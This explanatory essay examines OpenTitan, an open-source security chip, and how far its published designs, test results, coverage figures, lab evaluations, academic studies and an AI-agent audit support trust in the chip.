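# OpenTitan's open verification and the case for inspectable security chips

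## What OpenTitan is and what it publishes

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, the component that holds a device's keys and checks the first code it runs. The rest of the system depends on this component. Makers of security chips normally keep their designs secret, but OpenTitan publishes its hardware source code and the plans, test programs and results that its engineers use to check that code. Anyone may build a chip from the design without paying a fee. lowRISC, a not-for-profit company founded at the University of Cambridge in 2014, runs the project. Google started it with lowRISC and is the main user of the chips. Nuvoton manufactures them, and they have shipped in Chromebooks since March 2026.

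### One boot, step by step

When an OpenTitan chip powers up, its processor first runs code in read-only memory (ROM). OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, an early document that the project marks as preliminary, describes what happens next. The ROM code looks in flash memory for the next program, called ROM_EXT (for "ROM extension"). A header gives the program's start and end addresses, a signature, and the public key that should verify the signature. The ROM code computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the program and of any restrictions on which devices may run it, then checks the signature against that hash using a public key that the manufacturer stored in the ROM. Until the check succeeds, the processor can read the flash memory but cannot execute anything in it. If the signature is wrong, the ROM code tries a second copy, and if that fails too, the chip does not boot.

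ROM_EXT then uses the device owner's key to perform the same check on the owner's firmware. In the project's terms, the Silicon Creator is the party that set up the chip at manufacture, and the Silicon Owner is the party whose firmware the chip runs. A chip can change owners, but its Creator is permanent. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* includes a mode in which the manufacturer disables ownership changes, so in some versions the owner is permanent too.

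Once its own code has passed, the chip can verify the machine around it. In Google's data centres, root-of-trust chips called Titan sit between the flash memory that stores a server's boot code and the processors that run it (Google, 2024). A server is not allowed into production if its boot code fails the signature check.

Each stage verifies the next, but nothing verifies the ROM. If its code accepted a forged signature, every later check would be worthless, and no update could fix the flaw, because the factory writes the ROM while making the wafer and, according to OpenTitan's *ROM*, it "cannot be changed". Nor can an update fix errors in the RTL, the register-transfer-level code from which design tools generate the chip's logic gates, although later firmware can sometimes avoid using a faulty circuit. If a signing key is stolen, the Creator can disable it in chips not yet made, but chips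 already sold will always accept it.

The project's main defence is to keep the ROM code short. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* proposes adding a second section of ROM, which a manufacturer could patch by burning fuses, to chips that contain OpenTitan as one part among many. The base ROM would still be fixed, and the proposal describes it as "guaranteed to be fully verified and to be free of bugs". Somebody has to check that promise, but the buyer of a closed chip cannot, and has only the maker's documentation and perhaps a certificate from a laboratory that saw the design in confidence.

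### From announcement to Chromebooks

Google and lowRISC began OpenTitan in 2018 and announced it in November 2019, according to the project's published history. By June 2023, when the engineers froze the first chip's RTL, lowRISC counted ETH Zurich, G+D Mobile Security, Nuvoton, Winbond, Seagate, Western Digital, Rivos and zeroRISC among its partners and supporters. That chip, Earl Grey, is a stand-alone root of trust with 34 distinct reusable blocks and a small open-source processor core called Ibex. Nuvoton started producing Earl Grey in February 2025. Rivos has used a second design, Darjeeling, in its server chips.

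Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the 4 March post that announced the Chromebooks, also announced a move into Google's data centres, "expected to land later this year". It is unclear whether that has happened. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, a page from Fraunhofer AISEC, the German research institute that tested the chip in its laboratory, says near the top that the chip will "soon" go into Google data centres, but near the end that it is already "integrated into servers". In July 2026 lowRISC (2026) reported mass production but named only Chromebooks as a product. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* page says the chips are in "several Google products and services" and "are not open-market parts", so a researcher cannot simply order one.

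### The public record of one block

The UART, a serial port that sends and receives bytes over two wires, is about the simplest block in the chip, but its public file is substantial.

OpenTitan's *UART HWIP Technical Specification* specifies eight-bit words, an optional parity bit for catching errors, and room for 64 received bytes and 32 outgoing ones. Readers can also follow changes over time. In an older copy on a Google server, Open Se Cura's *UART HWIP Technical Specification*, the receive buffer holds only 32 bytes. The same folder contains the RTL and the checklist that engineers work through before they approve the block.

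OpenTitan's *uart testplan* lists the tests for the UART block. The first sends and receives a few bytes in parallel and checks that they arrive intact. Another writes random values into every control register, resets the block, and compares each register with its specified reset value. OpenTitan's *UART DV document* describes the testbench, the simulated environment in which the block runs. The engineers built it with UVM, the chip industry's standard method for reusable testbenches, and the source code is public.

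OpenTitan's *Hardware* page records the design and verification stages each version has reached. Version 1.0.0 of the UART reached D3 and V3, the final stages. The current version, 2.1.0, is one stage earlier, at D2S and V2S, where the S refers to countermeasures against attack. Some entries disclose limitations. For I2C, another serial interface, the listed verification stage broadly excludes the features for sharing a connection among several controllers.

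Finally, the project publishes its test results. In a run of 20 April 2026 published by lowRISC (2026), the UART passed all 27 tests. The tests exercised 99.17% of the lines in its RTL but reached only 50.53% functional coverage, which measures how many situations on a list drawn up in advance occurred during testing. In its March post, Google put functional coverage "above 90%" for the individual blocks. The gap doesn't show that Google's figure was wrong, since this was a single run of code still under development and sign-off figures may be much higher. But outsiders can see the gap and ask about it, which they can't do with a closed chip.

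### What the project keeps for members

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy, change and sell OpenTitan's design without joining the project. But lowRISC accepts code almost only from academics and members' employees, to keep other companies' patents out of the hardware. Members also govern the project. Under OpenTitan's *Project Governance*, gold members make up the Governing Board, and gold and silver members make up the Technical Committee.

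OpenTitan members get documents as well as votes. In January 2026 lowRISC introduced two cheaper membership tiers, silver and bronze. The announcement, *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* (2026), offered members in these tiers access to "private deliverables" that the partners had created while building and certifying the first chips. OpenTitan's membership page lists these deliverables. Each tier includes everything in the tiers below it.

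| Tier | Intended for | Material it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Firms that use a few blocks or write compatible software | Full test and coverage reports, linked from the results dashboard |
| Silver | Chipmakers that build OpenTitan blocks into their own chips | An analysis of coverage gaps for each block; integration documents, tools and checklist; settings for checking signals that cross between clocks or resets; fault-injection verification from before manufacture; information to help with Common Criteria certification |
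| Gold | Makers of complete, hardened OpenTitan chips | The checklist for sending a design to the factory; notice of security issues before fixes are in place, under a separate non-disclosure agreement |

Fault injection means disturbing a running chip, for example with a laser, to make it skip or corrupt a step. Common Criteria is an international scheme under which licensed laboratories evaluate security products. These evaluations involve confidential material, and lowRISC concedes in an essay on how open hardware differs from open software that this gives open chip projects "an unavoidable confidential component" in many markets. Neither the essay nor the membership page lists the individual certification papers or explains which of them would help an attacker. Some may be private because they are sensitive and others because they are worth paying for. lowRISC presents the whole package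 as a way to save time and money, which suggests that the commercial motive matters a good deal.

According to OpenTitan's *Available Data*, everyone can see a summary for each block, with the number of tests, the share that pass and several coverage figures, while test-by-test results and failure messages are for members. However, lowRISC has left at least one page of these detailed results, for the UART, on the open web. It shows that a stress test with random resets passed 18 times out of 20, and it includes the error message from a failure.

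Other things are missing for members and outsiders alike. A finished chip needs analogue circuits and memories whose designs belong to the chipmaker and the foundry (the factory that makes the chip) and are mostly closed. Rerunning the full set of tests requires expensive commercial software. lowRISC says a machine-readable bill of materials for the hardware is not due until 2027.

### The argument for openness

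lowRISC puts the case in one sentence: because the RTL is open, "both product manufacturers and consumers can be confident in its quality". It adds that academics, chipmakers, tool vendors and "friendly hackers" study the design and report the flaws they find. The project's home page, where OpenTitan calls the idea "security through transparency", likewise has the wider community auditing and improving the design. Google makes a similar claim about buyers, who can review and test the chip "with a degree of transparency never afforded before in security silicon".

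Google also appeals to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Publishing a sound design therefore gives attackers little help, but the principle gives no reason to think that a published design is sound. The owner of a Chromebook won't read the 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog (the language of the RTL and its testbenches) reported on the project's home page, so confidence has to come from other people's reading and testing. lowRISC's chief executive, Javier Orensanz Martinez, accepts this in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, where he pairs "radical transparency" with "ruthless, independent testing".

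Neither organisation sets its reasoning out in steps. The following four premises are a reconstruction of what it needs:

1. The design and the evidence about it are public.
2. The evidence shows that the design is sound.
3. Independent people examine the design, and the project acts on what they find.
4. The chip in the device is the published design.

The four premises can support a strong conclusion or a modest one. The strong conclusion is that a buyer no longer needs to trust the maker at all. This requires every premise to hold without exception, because a single closed circuit or unread file could hide a serious flaw. If each premise holds only to a useful degree, the modest conclusion still follows: a buyer has more reason to trust this chip than a comparable closed one.

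OpenTitan's own boot process also counts against the strong conclusion. The Silicon Creator signs ROM_EXT, which runs before the owner's firmware and handles the owner's keys. *Secure Boot* states that a new owner need not trust previous owners but must trust the Creator. Even if the hardware were fully published, the owner would still have to trust the Creator, unless they were the same party.

### Is the evidence public?

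The first premise holds for the digital design. Anyone can read the RTL of the UART or of a cryptographic engine, and the licence allows them to copy and test it. Most of the raw evidence is also public, so an outsider can see what the engineers planned to test, how they tested it and which stage they think they have reached, including some of the exceptions they made.

The project is less open with its own interpretation of that material. A sceptic would learn most from the coverage-gap analyses, which cover what the tests missed in each block, and from the fault-injection work, which helps show whether the countermeasures work. Both come with silver membership. An outsider with the right software could reconstruct part of the gap analysis from the public testbenches, at some expense. Academic and non-profit groups can join free or at a reduced rate, so the researchers most likely to look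 may be able to see these documents, but only as members of the project they are assessing. The advance notice of flaws for gold members is easier to defend, because telling manufacturers first is ordinary practice in software security and does the public little harm provided that disclosure follows.

The first premise is therefore strong enough to support the modest conclusion. Outsiders cannot see a closed chip's RTL or testbench, or its maker's internal gap analyses. Supporting the strong conclusion would also require the closed circuits and the certification papers.

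## How the design is tested and what the coverage figures mean

Most of the published evidence on whether the design is sound comes from simulation, in which a program imitates the RTL one clock cycle at a time while a testbench supplies inputs and checks the outputs. For some properties, the engineers instead use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the property holds for every possible input.

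### Testing the AES engine

The AES engine encrypts and decrypts data with the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher used worldwide. Like every block, it has a written plan that lists the tests and the situations they should create. In an older copy of its verification guide, OpenTitan asks the block's designers to review this plan face to face with other test engineers, the software team and the people who will fit the block into the chip.

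The testbench generates messages at random. In the procedure OpenTitan describes for AES, it first creates a queue of messages with random parameters but no content. It then expands each message into a configuration item and a series of data items, fills these with random data and sends them to the engine. Constraints keep the inputs legal, except in tests of how the engine handles illegal ones.

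A reference model encrypts the same messages in software. For cryptographic blocks, the engineers use open-source C libraries written outside the project as the model. The testbench's scoreboard compares the two results, and if they differ, an engineer must find out whether the fault is in the RTL, the model or the testbench. UVM divides this work among standard parts that other testbenches can reuse, so engineers don't have to rewrite the basic register tests for each block.

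Every random test also needs a seed, a number from which the simulator derives all its random choices. A new seed produces a new sequence of inputs, while reusing the seed from a failed run replays the failure exactly. The guide suggests running each test with 100 seeds a night, a number it describes as arbitrary. In lowRISC's *aes unmasked* results for 17 May 2026, the most common number of seeds per test was 50. In one of the 50 runs of a test that reseeds the engine's random-number generator, the scoreboard found output bytes that did not match. lowRISC published the seed, so anyone with the same simulator and the same version of the code can try to replay the failure.

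### Ibex and the whole chip

Testing a block alone keeps the simulations fast and makes unusual situations easier to create. Ibex, the processor core, also has its own testbench. In whole-chip tests, small C programs run on the simulated Ibex and use the other blocks, mainly to confirm that the engineers connected everything correctly. If a block has its own testbench, the engineers measure only whether the signals at its edges changed during these chip tests. A mistake that the AES block's own tests missed could easily go unnoticed in the chip tests too.

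Simulating the whole chip is slow, so lowRISC also tests the design on FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure to behave like a new design. These run much faster, but the tests can reach the design only through its firmware and pins. lowRISC needs more than a dozen FPGA boards for this work. Engineers later run the same tests on sample chips from the factory.

Outsiders can find the results hard to interpret. The chip-level results that lowRISC published for 26 March 2026 show failures in all 15 tests of how the ROM code handles bad or missing copies of ROM_EXT. Those tests cover the signature check on which the rest of the boot depends. But each ended within 19 seconds, while similar boot tests that passed took more than half an hour. The simulations probably stopped before the ROM code checked a signature, which would point to a fault in the test set-up.

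### Code coverage and functional coverage

A perfect pass rate means little if the tests exercised only half the design. Code coverage shows which parts of the RTL the tests reached. The simulator automatically records which lines and branches ran, which states the circuits entered and which signals switched in both directions. For functional coverage, engineers must first list the situations worth testing, such as an attempt to write to a full buffer.

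OpenTitan's guide uses a logic gate to explain why the project needs both. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if either is.

| Inputs | Output of an AND gate | Output of an OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a test of a two-input AND gate tries only the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both inputs and the output have taken both values, so code coverage is 100%. But an OR gate gives the same outputs for these pairs, so the test would not reveal that the designer had used the wrong gate. Functional coverage can show which cases are missing if the engineers list all four input combinations and record the output for each.

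Suppose a designer then adds a second AND gate and feeds both outputs into an OR gate, but nobody extends the list. The tests can complete the old list without using the second gate. Functional coverage would then be 100% with half the circuit untested, and only code coverage would reveal the gap.

Both patterns occur in the real design. An undated snapshot of lowRISC's dashboard for Earl Grey shows 96.1% code coverage but 13.6% functional coverage for the controller of the analogue-to-digital converter. OTBN, the processor that does the large-number arithmetic for public-key cryptography, has 100% functional coverage but 87.1% code coverage.

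Even two perfect coverage scores wouldn't show that the testbench can detect a wrong output. With the scoreboard switched off, the same inputs would run the same lines of RTL and produce the same code coverage.

### What the engineers exclude

Engineers can exclude code from the coverage count if it cannot run in a given chip or isn't worth the effort of testing. The guide lists five categories for these exclusions.

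| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| UNR | Code that no input can reach in this design |
| NON_RTL | Code that exists only for simulation |
| UNSUPPORTED | Features that are in the code but that this chip does not support |
| EXTERNAL | Items that another testbench covers |
| LOW_RISK | Items that are too hard to reach with the resources available and that the team considers low in risk and value |

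Designers must approve the exclusions in code review. For LOW_RISK items, engineers must also write an explanation. If they want to leave a whole documented feature untested, the software, architecture, design and verification teams must agree in advance. A formal tool can find much of the unreachable code automatically. OpenTitan (2024) lists the exclusion files used for a chip-level coverage report on the Earl Grey 1.0.0 release candidate. Many of them concern signals that are "tied off", or fixed at one value, so no test could change them.

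Those exclusions look harmless, but LOW_RISK exclusions deserve more suspicion in a security chip. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, and may need only a few commands to reach a state that random tests almost never reach. A coverage figure of 100% means the tests covered everything that was not excluded.

### Stages and sign-off

OpenTitan tracks each block through five verification stages. At V0, engineers are building the testbench and writing the plan. At V1, the testbench works and testing is under way. By V2 they have carried out the whole plan, by V2S they have verified the countermeasures, and at V3 verification is complete.

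An older copy of OpenTitan's *Signoff Checklist* required 90% code coverage, 70% functional coverage and a 90% pass rate in nightly runs for V2. V3 required 100% on all three, and the nightly runs had to keep passing for at least a week. The old verification guide gives 80% as the V2 coverage requirement, so the V2 thresholds have not been consistent. The V3 part of OpenTitan's *OTBN Checklist* still lists 100% code coverage and 100% functional coverage separately.

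A block's maintainer proposes each change of stage by editing a text file, and other contributors can object in code review. The Technical Committee gives final sign-off. The process is public, but the people who approve a block belong to the project.

Few blocks have reached V3. On OpenTitan's current list, the always-on timer and one recent version of HMAC, the block that authenticates messages, are at V3. AES is at V2S. A newer version of HMAC is only at V1, because a block goes back to an earlier stage when new features are added.

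The list for the OpenTitan Earl Grey 1.0.0 release matters more to a Chromebook owner. In the entries from the analogue-to-digital controller to I2C, the latest version of every block is at V2S. The only V3 entries in that range are older versions of HMAC and of GPIO, which controls general-purpose pins. The latest versions are also labelled as in development, although the project has a separate label for designs that are signed off and "available for tapeout", meaning ready for manufacture. The engineers apparently sent the chip for production without taking these blocks through the last stage of their own process.

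They may have had good reasons. OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions* warns that security hardening can badly disrupt nearly finished coverage work. But the checklist for sending a design to the factory is reserved for gold members, so outsiders cannot see what standard replaced V3.

The public paperwork is not always reliable either. The OTBN checklist marks every V2 and V3 item as "Not Started", including writing functional coverage, but marks all the later V2S items as done. Yet the dashboard reports 100% functional coverage for OTBN, so somebody must have done at least part of the V2 work without updating the checklist.

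### What "above 90%" and "40,000 tests" leave open

Google claims code and functional coverage "above 90%" for both the whole of Earl Grey and its blocks, which it says meets "the highest industry standards". In the lowRISC snapshot, 12 of 44 rows fall below 90% on at least one of the two measures. The row for the whole chip shows 99.5% functional coverage but 85.4% code coverage. Its overall figure, which averages these with a third measure, is 94.2%. In its post, Google doesn't explain whether its claim refers to averages, which version of the design it describes or how much the engineers had excluded.

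Some of the low figures have innocent explanations. KMAC, another cryptographic block, has about 74% code coverage in the snapshot, but only 62% of its runs passed. In lowRISC's results for the second chip design, Darjeeling, nearly all runs of the same KMAC variant passed, and code coverage was 94.3%. The UART's functional coverage was 50.53% in April, but that result came from only 27 tests. The snapshot includes 453 UART runs and shows 99.5%, so the April run probably used too few seeds.

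Running the tests with more random seeds does not seem to raise functional coverage for the analogue-to-digital controller. Coverage was 18.49% on 11 March 2026, when lowRISC ran each of the controller's tests once, and lower in the snapshot, which had 233 runs. Either important situations remain untested or the measurement is faulty, and the coverage-gap analysis that might show which is restricted to silver and gold members.

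Even a consistent 90% would not be exceptional. According to the project's own guide, "getting to 90% coverage via functional tests is easy" and the remainder is the hard part. In a presentation on sign-off at the processor designer Arm, Chattar (2020) gave targets of 95% for line and branch coverage, with an explanation for everything left uncovered. On Hacker News, a commenter who had worked on projects with 100% coverage rejected Google's claim of "highest industry standards" but considered the result decent by commercial standards. Another, who claimed to have worked on OpenTitan for several years, replied that most of the gaps "should be waived anyway". Both commenters are pseudonymous, but the second comment fits the guide's account of unreachable code.

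The figure of 40,000 tests refers to what OpenTitan's home page calls "test runs", so one test run with 50 different seeds counts 50 times. The Earl Grey snapshot adds up to about 23,800 runs and the Darjeeling one to about 20,900, which suggests that the total includes both designs. Running tests many times helps find rare bugs, but the number of runs doesn't show whether the tests check the right things.

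### Testing the countermeasures

For each block, engineers list the assets an attacker might want and the countermeasures that protect them. A security council reviews the list and the planned countermeasures, according to a later copy of OpenTitan's checklist. Several countermeasures recur across the chip, so the project tests them with shared code. One example is shadowed registers, which hold a second copy of an important setting so that the chip can raise an alarm if the copies disagree.

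In simulation, engineers can force a wrong value onto a signal inside the block and see whether the block detects it. In the AES results of 17 May, lowRISC reported passes in 655 of 700 such fault-injection runs. All 45 failures were timeouts. In 28, the job exceeded its time limit, and in 17, the test stopped after waiting for an event that never occurred. It's hard to tell from the published messages whether a timeout came from a fault that the AES engine failed to detect or from a slow simulation or testbench error.

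The same page has a clearer example of how a pass rate can mislead. Masking is a countermeasure that mixes secret data with random values so that the chip's power use reveals less about the key. The entry for key masking shows 50 passes out of 50, but these results are for the version of the engine built without masking. This can happen because the entry points to a general stress test, which checks whether the engine encrypts messages correctly, and an engine can do that while leaking its key.

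Coverage has the same limitation. It shows which lines ran and which situations occurred, but the RTL doesn't specify how much power the finished circuit will draw or which gates will sit next to each other, where one laser pulse might disturb several. Engineers need other checks for attacks that exploit power draw or gate placement, both after design tools have turned the RTL into gates and on the manufactured chip.

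### The simulators behind the results

The guide names VCS, a commercial simulator from Synopsys, as the tool for sign-off. Published runs from 2026 used either VCS or Cadence's Xcelium. lowRISC's *aes masked* (2026) shows that Xcelium was still in use for AES in August. Some of these products' licences prohibit lowRISC from sharing the logs outside the company, so it publishes summaries and error messages instead. It also keeps early results from sample chips private, partly because certification requires confidentiality and partly because most problems at that point are in the test equipment. It plans to release the final results.

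Verilator, an open-source tool that turns RTL into a fast software simulation, gives outsiders a free way to run the design. The guide lists it among the tools the project promotes and hopes will reach sign-off quality. Verilator's main weakness was running UVM testbenches, because they depend on SystemVerilog features that have no hardware equivalent, such as constrained random choices. Its developers have added support for more of these features, but the 2026 block results still came from commercial tools, so outsiders need a licence to reproduce them.

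### The Ibex proof

Outsiders can check the processor core, Ibex, much more thoroughly. lowRISC has proved, with some caveats, that Ibex follows the specification of RISC-V, its open instruction set. Given equivalent inputs, the Ibex RTL and the specification will produce the same memory operations in the same order, however long they run. lowRISC originally needed a commercial tool for this proof but has now reproduced all of it with open-source software.

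The specification is written in Sail, a language for defining exactly what each processor instruction must do. A compiler turns it into a SystemVerilog circuit that handles one instruction, interrupt or instruction-fetch error at a time. The circuit takes the processor's state before each of these events, including register contents, and computes what the state should be afterwards. The proof compares this with what Ibex does.

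An open-source program called Slang reads the SystemVerilog and passes it to Yosys, which converts the processor, the specification and about 900 properties into one compact file of logic. lowRISC had to extend the link between the two programs to handle the language used to write the properties. A third program, rIC3, then tries to prove each property or find a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it.

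Most of the proofs use induction over one or two steps. In the one-step case, rIC3 shows that a property holds at the start and that whenever it holds in one state, it must hold in the next, so it holds however long the processor runs. The overall proof is divided into stages, and each stage can assume the properties proved in earlier ones. The whole set takes less than 45 minutes on a good machine, and lowRISC reruns it automatically as Ibex changes.

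This proof is much stronger evidence than a random test, which can only try some of the possible inputs. Anyone can repeat it without buying a licence, and rIC3 can produce certificates that another program can check. A sceptic still has to trust the Sail specification and the tools that translate it, including lowRISC's own extension.

lowRISC lists three caveats, which it considers relatively minor: how Ibex fetches instructions, behaviour that the specification leaves undefined, and the precise configuration of Ibex in the proof. The last could matter a good deal to OpenTitan, because engineers can build Ibex with different features. lowRISC does not state whether it proved the configuration in Earl Grey. The company argues that any security property of RISC-V itself carries over to Ibex, but this does not extend to timing, power leakage or injected faults, and the proof covers none of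 the other blocks.

### How much the evidence supports

The second premise holds in a limited form, which is enough to support the modest conclusion but falls well short of supporting the strong one. The tests give good reason to believe that most of the digital design does what its specification requires in normal use, and the Ibex proof goes further for one critical component. The tests do not show that the design is free of bugs, and outsiders have found bugs in code that had already been tested. The coverage figures also do not establish that the countermeasures would stop a capable attacker.

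A large manufacturer may test a closed chip more thoroughly than OpenTitan tests its design, and Arm's coverage targets suggest that some companies aim higher. OpenTitan's advantage is that outsiders can look for gaps in its testing.

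## What outside reviewers have found

A hardware laboratory has attacked the OpenTitan chip, academics have studied its code, and a team of researchers has run AI agents over parts of it. Their work is the main evidence for the third premise, that independent people examine the design and the project acts on what they find. But many of these reviewers had ties to the project, and some have not published their findings.

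### The laboratory evaluation

Fraunhofer AISEC tested engineering samples and production chips. Its staff used chemical etching and precision milling to expose the silicon, and located the security-critical circuits partly by the faint light that chips emit as they run. They tried to cause faults with lasers and electromagnetic pulses, and looked for side channels, such as changes in power use that reveal a secret key. The institute's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* lists the processor core, the memory, OTBN and the cryptographic engines among the targets, and assumes a very strong attacker who has the chip in hand.

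These tests cover what simulation of the RTL cannot, but the public account describes methods and gives no measurements, such as how many power readings it would take to recover a key or how often a laser pulse got past a countermeasure. It also lists no weaknesses, though there were probably some, because Fraunhofer AISEC reports that the work "led to several hardening measures". The institute says these measures benefit future deployments and "future tape-outs" (designs yet to go to the factory), so today's Chromebooks may lack some of them. It does not appear to have published a fuller report.

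Fraunhofer AISEC worked with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, and tested the chip against the requirements of its planned deployments. lowRISC supplied expertise and special test firmware. That help probably made the testing more thorough, since a laboratory without it would spend much of its time finding out how the chip works. But it is unclear who paid for the testing or who decided what to leave out. The institute has now joined OpenTitan as a security testing partner.

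lowRISC's *OpenTitan's physical security testing framework* describes a public collection of more than 230 tests, though the results are less open than the tests. A program on the laboratory's computer sets up the equipment and sends each test's settings to firmware on the chip. The firmware signals on a pin just before a sensitive operation so that the laser fires or the recording begins at the right moment. It then reports whether any data was corrupted and whether the chip raised an alarm.

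Anyone with suitable equipment can run the side-channel tests on an FPGA board. Fault injection is harder to repeat, because faults in an FPGA often differ from those in a manufactured chip. lowRISC says in *OpenTitan's pre-silicon security simulation and verification* that it doesn't use FPGAs for such tests. An outsider would therefore need a real chip, and Nuvoton doesn't sell them on the open market. A chip taken from a Chromebook would presumably reject the test firmware, since it runs only code signed with its owner's key. CNX Software's *Nuvoton introduces the first security chip based on OpenTitan* (2025) mentions a possible alternative, a lowRISC demonstration board called Voyager 1 that was due to carry the chip.

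### Which certificates OpenTitan holds

The OpenTitan project advertises "security certified hardware Root of Trust designs" on its home page, *Open source silicon root of trust*. Further down the page, it says only that OpenTitan is "designed to support" certification under Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. lowRISC writes that the project "aims to achieve" AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding level of vulnerability analysis in Common Criteria. No OpenTitan chip appears to have a public certificate under either scheme. lowRISC has referred to work on certifying the first chips, so an evaluation may be under way.

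Some other certificates are easy to mistake for an OpenTitan certificate. Fraunhofer AISEC mentions EAL 7, the highest assurance level in Common Criteria, but that certification is for its laboratory site. Google's *Titan-BPN Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) concerns a chip with an Arm processor, whereas OpenTitan uses Ibex. Nuvoton has an active FIPS certificate, but NIST's *Certificate #5340* is for a module called Nuvoton Cryptographic Library 3.3, and nothing in the name links it to OpenTitan.

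Both of these FIPS entries are at Level 1, the lowest of four, and list protection against non-invasive attacks, such as power analysis, as not applicable. So a FIPS certificate for OpenTitan might not show that it resists the attacks Fraunhofer AISEC tried. Certification at AVA_VAN.5 would be much better evidence, because the evaluating laboratory would have to attempt such attacks and judge the results against an outside standard.

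### Academic studies of the code

In *SYNFI*, Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues (2022), mostly from Google and lowRISC, tested whether injected faults could defeat parts of the design. They examined the netlist, the list of gates and connections that design tools generate from the RTL, because the tools may, to save space, remove a duplicate circuit that exists only to catch faults. They worked with the project team to choose the modules they considered most critical.

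SYNFI, an open-source program, makes two copies of a small circuit and changes one or more gates in the second copy to imitate a fault. It then turns the pair into a logical formula. A SAT solver searches for values that make the formula true, which determines whether the fault can change the circuit's output without setting off an alarm.

The AES engine had no protection against such faults at the time. AES scrambles data in a fixed number of rounds, and an attacker who stops the engine early makes the encryption much weaker. SYNFI tested 18 single faults on the round counter, and 10 changed its value. Single faults could also falsely set the signal that marks a result as ready, which would release partly encrypted data to software.

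Nasahl and colleagues then designed repairs. They added a second counter that counts down, so the two counters must always add up to the total number of rounds. They also encoded the ready signal in three bits instead of one and ran three copies of the state machine, the circuit that sets this signal.

| Circuit | Fewest simultaneous faults that worked | Combinations tried | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
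| Round counter, unprotected | 1 | 18 | 55.6% |
| Round counter, protected | 2 | 34,652 | 0.13% |
| Ready signal, one bit | 1 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Ready signal, three bits | 3 | 8,436 | 15.3% |
| Three copies of the state machine | 3 | 35 million | 0.02% |

The result for the protected counter covers only the step from round 1 to round 2. The researchers argue that this step is enough to show that the design tools had not removed the protection. Other modules, including the controller that decides whether debugging is allowed, already had defences that withstood or detected at least single faults. Outsiders can repeat much of the work with open-source design tools, though the team's main results used a proprietary library of gates.

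In a second study, Andres Meza and four co-authors examined the controller for OpenTitan's one-time-programmable memory, which holds data needed for secure boot. They used information-flow tracking, which follows secret data through a simulation to see what it can influence. An ordinary test might confirm that the controller returns the right value but miss that part of a secret also reaches a place where an attacker could read it. The team used OpenTitan's threat model to work out where information must not flow, wrote these requirements as formal properties, and checked them with Radix, a tool from Cycuity.

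*OpenTitan Security Verification* (IEEE Computer Society, 2025) describes finding a potential weakness, tracing its cause and reporting it with a proposed solution. In *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024), Ciani, Parisi and colleagues record that the project accepted their hardware patch. This study, too, had a close tie to the project. An older OpenTitan description of its governance lists Dominic Rizzo, who co-wrote both this study and SYNFI, as project director.

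The clearest case of outside review began in 2023, when researchers from Ruhr University Bochum, UCLouvain and KU Leuven approached the project about analysing its AES engine with PROLEAD, an open-source tool from Bochum. They were writing a paper on how to generate the random values that masking needs. PROLEAD simulates a circuit with fixed inputs and with random ones, then tests whether the signals inside it differ statistically between the two. If they do, the masking is probably leaking.

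The AES engine passed, but the researchers pointed out a potential weakness in the generator that supplied its random values. The formal tool that lowRISC normally uses to check masking cannot examine how the masking and the generator work together. lowRISC adopted the design the researchers recommended, reran the experiments before the first production chip went to the factory, and published the set-up so that others could repeat the experiments.

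lowRISC also describes a joint study with French and Austrian researchers, among others, of Ibex's lockstep protection, in which two copies of the processor run the same program and the chip compares them. They found a way to defeat it with an injected fault, and the project fixed the flaw before manufacture.

### An audit by AI agents

The most recent review needed far less human reading. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that looks for security bugs in roots of trust. One agent first surveys the project and summarises which inputs each part should trust and which odd-looking code is deliberate. For example, OpenTitan's boot code represents true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. An agent without this background might report the code as redundant or overlook a place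 that lacks the protection.

Other agents then examine one file each and report suspected bugs. A reviewing agent rejects reports that the source code doesn't support. For each remaining report, another agent tries to write a test that triggers the bug in the project's own test environment, without changing the production code.

Researchers scanned two parts of OpenTitan once each with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they chose partly for its low price. The scans flagged eight bugs, and maintainers confirmed all eight as security-relevant and previously unknown. Three were in the 1,300 lines of ROM_EXT, the first boot program that can be updated, which cost about $47 to scan. The other five were in 23,500 lines of Earl Grey's RTL, which cost about $146 to scan.

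"Security-relevant" bugs include code that lets hostile input break a security objective and code that lacks a countermeasure the threat model requires, so an attacker may not be able to exploit every such bug on its own. The researchers also added their own objective, that the chip's services remain available. They are withholding the details while the projects prepare fixes, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the bugs are.

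In the published results, the agents produced working tests for two of the firmware bugs and all five RTL bugs. MacDonald and colleagues explain that such a test can never confirm a missing defence against fault injection. At least seven of the eight bugs are therefore probably of another kind.

It's also unclear whether the chips in Chromebooks have any of these bugs. The researchers do not state which version of OpenTitan they scanned, and the public code has kept changing since engineers froze the first chip's RTL, so some or all of the five RTL bugs could be newer than the chip.

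OpenTitan probably has more bugs to find. The researchers also tested the system on 34 known bugs in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. It found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, the first agents had found 18, but the reviewing agent wrongly dismissed eight of them. When the system scanned one part of Caliptra five times, 16 of the 25 issues it reported appeared in only one scan. OpenTitan had only two scans, each of a different part, and neither covered the ROM code. The RTL scan covered the top level, which connects the blocks and contains chip-specific ones such as the flash controller.

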